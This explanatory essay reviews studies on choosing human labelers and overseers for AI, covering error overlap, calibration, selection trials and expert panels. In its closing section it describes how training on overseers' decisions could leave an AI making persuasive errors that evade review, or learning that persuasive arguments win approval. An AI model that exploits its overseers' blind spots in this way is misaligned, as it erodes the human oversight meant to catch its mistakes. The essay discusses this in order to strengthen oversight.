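Shi and colleagues measured overlap on 3,957 items that resemble oversight work, such as spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. They collected judgments from 416 online raters and took the most common answer among three raters for each item. Without help, these committees were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The committee alone was right on 12.7% of items, and Sonnet alone on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore have been right 78.0% of the time.

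People's errors were also less correlated with a model's errors (0.41) than the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini were with each other (0.60). In the worked example, the correlation with the AI's errors is 0.80 for A and 0.28 for B.

But people corrected fewer of the AI's errors when they had its help. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. On the items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, the committees' accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it. In another condition, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of the answers for the rater to review. On the items that Gemini got wrong, accuracy was 36.2% without help and 21.8% with it. On items that the models got right, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with Sonnet's help and 11.5 points higher with Gemini's.

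A person's overlap with the AI can therefore change when they see its answers. Working alone, B gets seven of the AI's errors right. If B lost corrections at the rate seen with Sonnet's suggestions, that number would fall to about four. A test that measures overlap without showing people the AI's answers could therefore overstate what they will contribute once they see them. Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't establish that the help caused the change. Their raters were also crowdworkers, so experts might keep more of their corrections.

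The researchers also tested rules for choosing automatically between the person's answer and the model's, such as following whichever was more confident. Across 260 combinations of dataset, method and model, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points worse than always using the source that was more accurate overall. The 12.7% of items that only people got right left room for improvement, but the rules could not reliably identify them.

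Low overlap between partners' errors may matter more as both partners improve. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) derives a limit on the correlation between two partners' errors, above which combining their answers by confidence cannot outperform both of them. The limit is 0.8 for two partners who are each 80% accurate, and it falls as accuracy rises. The exact figure is uncertain, because the rule implies a limit above 0.8 for two radiologists with 75% accuracy, yet the paper's own example treats a correlation of 0.8 as probably too high for them.

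### Counting the same evidence twice

Overlap can also harm people who don't notice it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who estimates an unknown quantity with advice from an AI. The world contains many small clues about the quantity. The person has some of them, the AI has some, and each forms an estimate by averaging. The overlap, λ, is

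λ = clues that both have / all the clues that the AI has

If λ is 0, everything the AI knows is new to the person. If λ is 1, the AI has nothing to add.

The person in the model makes one of the radiologists' mistakes, called correlation neglect. They treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own, so they double-count the clues that both estimates use.

Let *h* be the precision of the person's information, *m* the precision of the AI's, and *c* the precision of what everyone knows beforehand. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error, so higher is better. The person's average squared error is

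alone: 1 / (*c* + *h*)

with AI: 1 / (*c* + *h* + *m*) + 2λ*m* / (*c* + *h* + *m*)²

The first term in the second line is the error the person would have if all the AI's clues were new. The second term is the penalty for overlap.

When λ is below one half, the AI always helps. When λ is above one half, it helps only if

*m* > (*c* + *h*)(2λ − 1)

One half is the turning point because, when a weak AI contributes a few clues, each new clue reduces the error and each repeated clue increases it by the same amount. If more than half are repeats, the person ends up worse off. A strong enough AI can still help, because it contributes enough new clues to outweigh the double-counting.

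The threshold rises with *h*, so an AI has to be more precise to help someone who already knows more. If *c* is 1 and λ is 0.8, an expert with a precision of 4 needs an AI with a precision above 3, while a colleague with a precision of 3 needs one above 2.4. An AI with a precision of 2.7 would help the colleague and harm the expert.

The expert would still do better, though, because at the same λ the formula always gives the person with better information a smaller error. The colleague can do better than the expert only if they know different things. The table shows this for an AI with a precision of 2.

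| Person | Precision | Overlap λ | Error alone | Error with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 4 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.208 |
| Colleague who knows much the same as the AI | 3 | 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.256 |
| Colleague who knows different things | 3 | 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.189 |

The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the quantity and the errors follow normal distributions, that the clues are equally reliable, and that any two clues have unrelated errors. It also assumes that the person knows exactly how reliable they and the AI are, and that their only mistake is ignoring the overlap. But the radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, which would reduce the double-counting. Amin and colleagues leave measuring λ in real work to future studies, so nobody can yet use the threshold to decide which doctors should have an AI.

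In the model, AI advice does harm only because of correlation neglect. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap between the AI's information and their own would always gain if the AI had anything new, but would gain less the more they already knew, because they would have less room to improve.

Amin and colleagues also argue that λ should stay roughly stable as AI improves, as long as the AI keeps using the same kinds of sources. An expert who has information the AI can't get, such as from examining the patient, may therefore remain useful for longer than one who has mastered the same textbooks as the AI. That advantage could disappear if developers gave the AI new sensors or records.

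### Why confidence cannot settle disagreements

When an expert and an AI disagree, following whichever is more confident can do worse than always following the less accurate of the two, even if both are well calibrated. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for yes-or-no questions on which each partner gives a calibrated probability. The same is true of any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into an answer, unless the rule in effect always follows the same partner.

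Such a situation is easy to construct. Suppose that, for each of 120 cases, an expert and an AI both give the probability that the answer is yes.

| Cases | Expert's probability | AI's probability | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | All yes |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | All no |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | All no |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 8 yes, 2 no |

Both partners are perfectly calibrated. Each gives a 90% probability of yes in 100 cases, of which 90 are a yes, and a 40% probability in 20 cases, of which 8 are a yes. Each is right in 102 cases alone. But if the team follows the more confident partner, it answers yes in all 20 disagreements, is wrong every time, and is right in only 92 cases overall. Averaging the two probabilities gives 65% for each disagreement, so the team still answers yes and is again right in 92 cases.

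Calibration measures how often an expert who says 90% is right, but the team needs to know how often that expert is right when the AI disagrees. With a record of past disagreements, this team would learn to follow the less confident partner and be right in 112 cases. Peng and colleagues note that methods for combining predictions usually succeed either because they learn from such records or because the partners' errors are independent. Their result shows only that calibration can't guarantee that human–AI teams succeed, not that they usually fail.

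The one exception is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated partner who is completely certain. Peng and colleagues suggest making one partner the default and letting the other overrule only obvious errors. In the 100-item example, suppose the AI's answer stands unless the expert is certain that it is wrong. Neither expert would then change a right answer to a wrong one. A could correct at most three errors and B at most seven, so B would be the better partner if B was certain about more of the AI's errors than A was. This rule removes most of the risk in choosing B, but a calibrated expert will rarely be completely certain about a hard item.

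Some organisations let a system decide which cases go to a person and which to the AI. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the system must identify where each partner is better, and that this gets harder as the person's expertise grows. If the expert relies on information that the system can't observe, such as years of knowing a patient, the system can't fully learn when to defer. An excellent doctor may then add less than they could because the system sends them the wrong cases.

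### Averages across hundreds of experiments

The largest reviews compare experiments rather than individual experts. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 effect sizes, or differences between average scores, from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

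The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, outperforming people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination beat people alone by 0.74 but fell 0.54 short of the AI. People therefore gained more from working with a stronger AI, but using the AI alone would have been more accurate.

In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published an update in which AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. It covers only generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53. But in the 171 effect sizes from experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

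Whether the person or the AI performed better alone was again the strongest predictor of whether AI helped people. The gain over people working alone was large when the AI was stronger, but not when people were stronger (*p* = 0.007). This result is less encouraging for experts than the 2024 review, in which people who were better than the AI still clearly gained from its help.

The update also supports the idea that how people use AI matters. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, whether compared with the person alone or with the better of the two working alone. The 2024 review had found no reliable effect of dividing the work, but only three of its experiments had assigned separate parts in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the new comparisons as exploratory. They ran many of them without correcting for multiple comparisons, and experiments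 that divide the work may differ from the others in other respects.

### Learning when to trust the AI

The low average scores may partly reflect how researchers design their experiments. In a typical study, participants worked through only about 30 items and got no feedback on which answers were right, according to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), the published version of their re-analysis of the 2024 review. Participants therefore had little chance to improve what the worked example calls *p*.

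Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition. Human-AI combinations scored 0.12 higher than the better of the person and the AI with feedback and 0.17 lower without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The estimated difference between having feedback and not having it was 0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.69.

Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. Human-AI combinations scored 0.30 above the better of the person or the AI alone when people got both explanations and feedback, but 0.31 below it when they got only explanations. Explanations may mislead people until they have seen how often the AI is wrong. That would be consistent with the fact-checkers accepting the AI's mistakes when they saw its reasoning and verdict.

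However, the positive figure comes from only 24 effect sizes, and no study in the review randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the studies with feedback may have used tasks on which the AI's mistakes are easier to spot. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues found item-by-item data, people learned to follow a more accurate AI only when they had useful signals to learn from. This would raise the scores of people who had relied on the AI too little, but it is not the same as learning to catch its errors.

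If feedback does help, an expert with unusual knowledge, like B, has the most to gain from learning when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. But feedback has to be prompt and accurate to be useful, and people overseeing advanced AI will often get none.

### Differences between studies and differences between people

The reviews found that people gain more when the AI is better than they are. This doesn't imply that the weaker members of a given group will gain more than the stronger ones.

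Suppose people in one study average 60 alone and gain an average of 12 points with AI, while people in another average 80 alone and gain 4. Across the two studies, higher solo scores go with smaller gains, and *b* in the straight-line model seems to be −0.4. But in the first study, people who score 55 alone might gain 10 points and those who score 65 might gain 14. In the second, people who score 75 might gain 2 and those who score 85 might gain 6. Stronger people would then gain more within each study, where *b* is +0.4.

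This can happen because studies differ in much more than their participants' skill. People may outperform the AI in one study because they are experts, because the AI is poor, or because the task suits people.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review discusses an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on two tasks. On the fake hotel reviews, people with the AI did worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves.

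The people who did well on birds came from the same pool as those who did badly on hotel reviews, so the comparison is between tasks rather than individuals. It can't show whether the best bird-watchers in the group made better use of the AI than the worst. If they did, that would be a good reason to choose the strongest expert.

Averages over hundreds of experiments are therefore less useful for choosing whom to pair with AI than one experiment that tests the same people with and without it. In the radiology data, for example, the AI was better than most of the readers, yet the readers' skill without AI barely predicted how much they gained from it.

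## How to choose labelers and overseers

An organisation can test its own candidates with and without AI before deciding which of them to pair with it. According to published accounts, research teams and AI developers choose the annotators who label their data in other ways, mostly by academic credentials or by how well annotators agree with each other or with the developers' own answers.

### How teams choose annotators now

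For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. All ten had faced the choice of experts, crowdworkers, AI or some mixture. They saw experts as the gold standard, but seven said that cost or time kept them from using experts regularly.

Seven also judged quality by how often annotators agreed with one another. Agreement is easy to calculate, but annotators can agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way. Several interviewees knew this and aimed for high agreement anyway, because outsiders expect it. Very few teams check whether an annotator gives the same answer twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported such a check.

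AI companies publish little about whom they choose as labelers. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed documents that five developers had released about six model families. In 2022, OpenAI said it screened its roughly 40 contractors mainly by how well their judgments matched its researchers'. Anthropic said that year that it had picked its most prolific crowdworkers without filtering them by agreement. For later models, Chalkidis found almost no detail from either company.

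Other projects select people by credentials. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce research on language models, required specialists to meet two of three conditions: a PhD or several publications, recent papers at leading venues, and experience as a reviewer. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) recruited 52 AI experts with similar backgrounds to rate how far AI could automate various tasks. Despite their credentials, the experts' agreement was only 0.54 on one question and 0.51 on another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

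*Thomson* (2026), a report on a language model, recommends testing experts on a varied batch of difficult cases, where they are most likely to disagree. Difficult cases make a better test than easy ones, but the aim is still agreement.

None of these methods measures how well people work with AI. Screening for agreement can exclude useful people, because someone who makes different mistakes from everyone else will agree with them less often. In the earlier example, expert A agreed with the AI on 96 items and expert B on only 83, although B could correct more of the AI's errors.

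### Supplying judgments and catching errors

The right test for a labeler or overseer depends on what their judgments are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for people whose ratings train a language model. If annotators stand in for the designers, it is sensible to test whether they agree with the designers. If they provide evidence about facts, such as whether a medical answer is true, they need expertise. If they decide on the public's behalf how the system should behave, they should be a representative sample of the public, and we should expect them to disagree with each other.

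Solo skill matters directly when a developer needs facts that the AI can't supply, because a label made without AI is only as good as the labeler. The best way to test these labelers is with the kinds of questions the AI gets wrong, since a correct label adds little where the AI was already right. Developers should also hide the AI's answers from them. Otherwise they may repeat the AI's mistakes, as the fact-checking raters often did once they saw its verdict.

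Overseers should be chosen by how well they perform with AI assistance. Some jobs that companies call labeling are actually oversight. For example, if a job involves using an AI assistant to compare two long AI-written reports, candidates should be tested with the assistant.

### A selection trial

To test candidates for overseer roles, an employer would collect the AI's outputs from real work, ask specialists to confirm which are correct, and insert mistakes into some of them. Candidates would then review the outputs with the same tools and time limits as on the job, deciding whether to accept each one and estimating the probability that it contains an error.

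The trial should record false alarms as well as errors caught, because a candidate who rejects everything catches every error. Suppose one candidate catches 75% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of correct outputs, while another catches 60% and wrongly rejects 10%. A standard measure of the ability to tell the two kinds of output apart is

sensitivity = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct outputs rejected)

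where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. Both candidates score about 1.5. They are equally good at the task, but the first is more suspicious. If 50 of 1,000 outputs contain errors, the first candidate will catch 7.5 more of them than the second, at the price of 95 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if missing an error costs more than about 13 false alarms, and an employer could also just ask the second candidate to be stricter.

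How suspicious people are depends partly on how many errors they have been seeing. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 290 users of a platform where people compete to label medical images. The users looked for cancerous white blood cells. The platform revealed the correct answer after each judgment on a third of the images and gave no feedback on the rest. The share of cancerous cells in the images without feedback was always 20%. When the share in the images with feedback was 50% instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the images without feedback and raised more false alarms there.

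People catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, so a trial in which half the outputs contain errors will make candidates look more vigilant than they would be in a job with few errors. How well candidates distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones is a fairer basis for comparison than the share of errors they catch. Employers could also help keep the people they hire vigilant by continuing to mix planted errors, with feedback, into the real work.

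To find out whether a cheaper test without AI would work as well in future, the employer would also need each candidate's solo score. Each candidate would review a randomly chosen set of outputs with the AI tools and the rest without them. The employer should then use split sampling, as Yu and colleagues did with the radiologists, using different unassisted outputs to measure solo skill and gain.

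If candidates answer before and after seeing the AI's advice, the trial can also record how each person uses the advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong first diagnoses with the AI's help, depending on the doctor. They sometimes also gave up a correct diagnosis, but all of them improved overall.

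The people who decide whom to hire should not see records of how often labelers switch to an AI's answer. Almog (2025, *Barriers to AI Adoption*) hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with an AI's recommendations, and offered the best of them more work at double the pay. An evaluator saw each freelancer's accuracy and, for some freelancers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Freelancers who knew that the evaluator would see their switching switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the others, and were less accurate (76.4% compared with 79.1%).

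They did this even though Almog had told them that the evaluator would judge only how accurate they were likely to be on the same task with the same AI. Telling them that the evaluator already knew of their good track record didn't help either. Their worry was justified, because when Almog later asked freelancers to rate one another, the freelancers penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer. A trial that makes reliance on AI visible would therefore measure candidates' concern for their image as well as their skill. The same could happen on the job if managers monitor how often reviewers agree with the AI. Almog's task was simple, so the effect on experts with reputations to protect could be larger or smaller.

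### When a trial is worth the cost

How much an employer gains from a trial depends on how well solo skill already predicts assisted performance. If scores are normally distributed, the top 10% of candidates average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. If an employer picks the top 10% on a test whose scores correlate at *r* with assisted performance, those candidates' assisted performance will average 1.755 × *r* standard deviations above the mean.

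A trial is never perfectly accurate. Suppose its reliability is 0.5, so half of the variation in its scores reflects lasting differences in assisted performance and the rest is luck. Its correlation with assisted performance is then √0.5, or 0.71, and people picked from the top 10% of scores would average 1.24 standard deviations above the mean in assisted performance. The table compares this with a solo test and with the best combination of the two, assuming the solo test has no measurement error.

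| Correlation of solo skill and assisted performance | Solo test | Trial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 (estimate for radiologists) | 1.61 | 1.24 | 1.63 |
| 0.77 (first worked example) | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.48 |
| 0.50 (estimate for office writing) | 0.88 | 1.24 | 1.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

For the radiologists, a trial of this quality would add almost nothing to a good solo test, and replacing the solo test with it would be a mistake. When the correlation is only 0.20, the trial provides nearly all the useful information.

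The size of a standard deviation in points, however, depends on how widely assisted scores vary. In both earlier examples with a correlation of 0.20, adding the trial to the solo test improves the choice by 0.9 standard deviations. That is only about 1.8 points in the example with *b* = −0.9, but about 18 points in the one with *b* = 0, where assisted scores vary widely.

Proving that one candidate is better than another takes a very long trial. To tell a reviewer who catches 60% of errors from one who catches 70%, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of planted errors each must review is

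(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 350

If a quarter of the outputs contain errors, each candidate has to review 1,400 outputs to see 350 errors, which takes almost three weeks of full-time work at five minutes per output. Giving both candidates the same outputs reduces the number of errors needed if they tend to find the same errors hard. If they get the same result (both catch it or both miss it) on 70% of the errors, about 230 errors are enough.

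Choosing well from a large group takes much less testing. Suppose candidates catch 65% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people. About 23 planted errors then give a reliability of 0.5, because the variance due to luck (0.65 × 0.35 / 23) roughly equals the true variance between people (0.1²). If every fourth output contains an error, the trial takes less than eight hours. The top 10% of scorers will catch about 77% of errors on average. Some people chosen will be worse than some rejected, but the chosen group will be much better than a random one. If candidates differ by only 5 points, the same reliability requires about 91 errors, and the benefit is half as large.

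### Panels instead of individuals

An organisation may not need to find the best individual if it can combine several people whose errors differ. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined doctors' and language models' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases. Doctors and five models each listed up to five diagnoses per case. A first choice earned one point, a second choice half a point, a third choice a third of a point and so on. The researchers weighted these points by the accuracy of the source and ranked the diagnosis with the highest total first.

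Together, the five models did better than 85% of the doctors, yet adding a single doctor still improved their list of diagnoses. When a model left out the correct diagnosis, an individual doctor included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model, and a panel of five doctors did so 55% to 65% of the time. The models agreed with one another more than with doctors, especially when they were wrong.

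Zöller and colleagues did not choose the doctors for their skill. Every doctor's answer counted equally, and senior doctors performed about as well as those still in training. The doctors answered without seeing the models' lists, so the AI couldn't mislead them, and a formula settled disagreements instead of a person. A job like this calls for people who do well on their own and tend not to make the same mistakes as the AI, and their skill at using AI doesn't matter.

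The models date from 2024 or earlier. The doctors contributed least with the best model, and they may contribute even less with current ones. The cases were written summaries that editors had selected, which may have made them harder than ordinary clinic cases.

Panels cost more than individuals. Zöller and colleagues suggest asking a second expert only when the first disagrees with the AI. If they disagree in 20% of cases, the organisation pays for an average of 1.2 expert judgments per case instead of 2. But the second expert will never see cases where the first expert and the AI make the same mistake. Organisations can also save experts' time by sending them only the items on which the AI has low confidence, as in the fact-checking experiment.

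Majority votes can do harm when most reviewers miss the same kind of error. If each of three reviewers independently has a 60% chance of catching an error, at least two of them will catch it 65% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, at least two will catch it 35% of the time, which is worse than a single reviewer. Epping and colleagues found this pattern in earlier data on students who looked for cancerous cells. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and larger panels missed more.

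For rare and serious errors, it may be better to investigate whenever anyone on the panel raises an alarm. If three independent reviewers each have a 40% chance of catching an error, together they would catch 78% of errors. But if each wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs, the panel will wrongly flag about 14%.

The share of votes is also an unreliable measure of confidence. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 sets of labels from human annotators and found that vote shares generally understated how likely the majority was to be right. For example, suppose three people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and both answers are equally common. When they vote two to one, the majority is right 80% of the time, although its vote share is only 67%. More complex methods, which estimate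 each annotator's accuracy, were overconfident. Organisations that use a panel's confidence to decide which labels to recheck should therefore first test that confidence against known answers.

### Calibration, feedback and training data

Poor calibration is sometimes easier to correct than to avoid through hiring. In the experiment by Epping and colleagues, half of the users gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The researchers corrected these with the formula

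ln[*f* / (1 − *f*)] = α × ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] + β

where *p* is the stated probability and *f* is the corrected one. They chose α and β to fit the images with known answers. If α is 1 and β is 1.1, for example, a probability of 30% becomes 56%. The crowd's averages needed a correction of this kind. After the researchers had corrected individuals but not yet the crowd, about three-quarters of the images with an average between roughly 29% and 43% really were cancerous.

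Individual corrections raised people's miss rate from 35–40% to about 60% when known images had the same 20% share of cancerous cells as the others. Further correcting the averages for groups of nine reduced the groups' miss rate to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Groups that gave yes-or-no answers missed 28%.

The researchers also trained image classifiers on the labels. Those trained on the fully corrected labels missed fewer cancerous cells in new images than those trained on the other labels, and their probabilities were closer to the truth. *Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems* (2026), a related paper by the same team, also reports that training on corrected probabilities made classifiers more accurate and brought them closer to experts' judgments. But it reports a trade-off between matching human uncertainty and the classifier's own calibration.

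These experiments support asking labelers for probabilities and correcting them. They don't show that hiring better-calibrated labelers would produce a better AI, because the researchers improved the labels' calibration afterwards. Correction also can't make a labeler better at telling the two kinds of cell apart, because with a positive α it keeps every image in the same order. A developer with enough known answers to correct the labels can put more weight on labelers' ability to tell right from wrong than on their calibration.

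Overseers have to decide on the spot whether to overrule the AI, so a later correction is less useful to them. Training might help. The re-analysis by Berger and colleagues suggested that people work better with AI when they learn whether their decisions were right, but this feedback may not improve their calibration. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which feedback did not improve calibration, and reports a test of another method with 300 novices who judged the same kind of cell images.

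After 100 images with feedback, the novices saw predictions from an AI that was 94% accurate, then took a test without it. Some saw cautious probabilities, some saw probabilities that matched the AI's true accuracy, and some saw only yes or no. Only the group that saw cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with calibration error falling from about 0.063 to 0.041. Their estimates became less extreme overall, but they had not learned which images deserved more confidence. The test took place in the same session, so the improvement may not last. Hegeman and colleagues also note that showing more certain predictions can lead to better decisions while people are using the AI, so the best display for training may not be the best for work.

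Calibration is hard to measure in a short trial. According to Hegeman and colleagues, estimating how miscalibrated one person is often takes 100 or more judgments. The eight-hour trial described above has 92 outputs, so it could reveal severe overconfidence but not small differences between candidates.

### Overseeing AI that knows more than people

A trial needs outputs already known to be right or wrong, so it can test people only on problems that experts can settle, perhaps with much more time than the candidates get. Advanced AI may produce work that no expert can judge. Someone good at catching a wrong date in a contract may be no better than anyone else at catching a subtle flaw in a new research method, and no trial with known answers can rule this out.

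Even on problems that experts can settle, planted errors may differ from real ones. A person who inserts a mistake will tend to choose one that people can recognise, while the AI's own mistakes may fit smoothly into its argument. Using the AI's real mistakes is better, but a trial can only include those that someone has already noticed. Two researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed raised the same problem with known answers in annotation, which will systematically fail to reveal certain errors if they aren't representative.

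The ranking of candidates could also change with the next model. If people's assisted performance with the current model correlates at 0.5 with their performance with the next one, the benefit of the trial falls from 1.24 to 0.62 standard deviations. A solo test would then be better if it correlated above about 0.35 with performance with the new model. Centaur chess is encouraging, because players' past results with engines predicted their later ones even as engines improved. But the rules of chess stayed the same, whereas a new AI model may be used for different tasks and make different kinds of errors.

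Training an AI on overseers' decisions could make the trial misleading by changing which errors the AI makes. Suppose the AI makes 100 obvious errors and 25 persuasive ones in a month. Developers then train it to avoid whatever overseers reject, which removes 90 of the obvious errors and none of the persuasive ones. The table shows how two imaginary overseers would do.

| Overseer | Obvious errors caught | Persuasive errors caught | All errors caught before training | All errors caught after training |
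|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 95% | 20% | 80% | 41% |
| Emil | 85% | 50% | 78% | 60% |

A trial before training would slightly favour Dina, but Emil is a much better overseer afterwards. This can happen even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because training removes the errors that people notice. The problem would be worse if the AI also learned that persuasive arguments win approval, because persuasive errors could then become more common.

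Employers can reduce these risks, but not remove them, by repeating the trial with each new model, reporting results separately for obvious and persuasive errors, and keeping some reviewers' judgments out of the training data so that the AI can't adapt to them. If these reviewers start finding errors that the regular overseers accept, the AI may have learned which errors those overseers miss.

### The case for domain experts

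Because it is so uncertain what a trial can predict, there is a good case for starting with domain experts. None of the experiments established that weaker people overtake stronger ones when both use AI. In the mammography experiment, experience helped most when the AI was wrong, which is when an organisation needs an overseer. Experts can still do some of the work themselves if the AI tool fails or they stop trusting it. Organisations also need experts to write planted errors and confirm the correct answers.

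Experts may also be harder for an AI to mislead, because they can compare its claims with what they already know, whereas a non-expert may have only the AI's argument to go on. This is plausible but largely untested with AI systems that know more than the experts do. But experts can make too little use of good advice, as the national security forecasters did with an algorithm.

The similar results of senior and trainee doctors suggest that job titles and degrees are not enough to identify the right experts. An employer could recruit from the field, test candidates' skill without AI, and use a trial with AI to choose among those who do well. It should also consider outsiders, but allow for luck in their scores. Suppose that, in an employer's past trials, experts caught 70% of errors on average and outsiders 60%. An outsider now catches 78% and an expert 70%. If the trial has a reliability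 of 0.5 within each group, the best estimate for each candidate is halfway between their own score and their group's average. That is 69% for the outsider and 70% for the expert, so the outsider's eight-point lead is not quite enough to justify choosing them.
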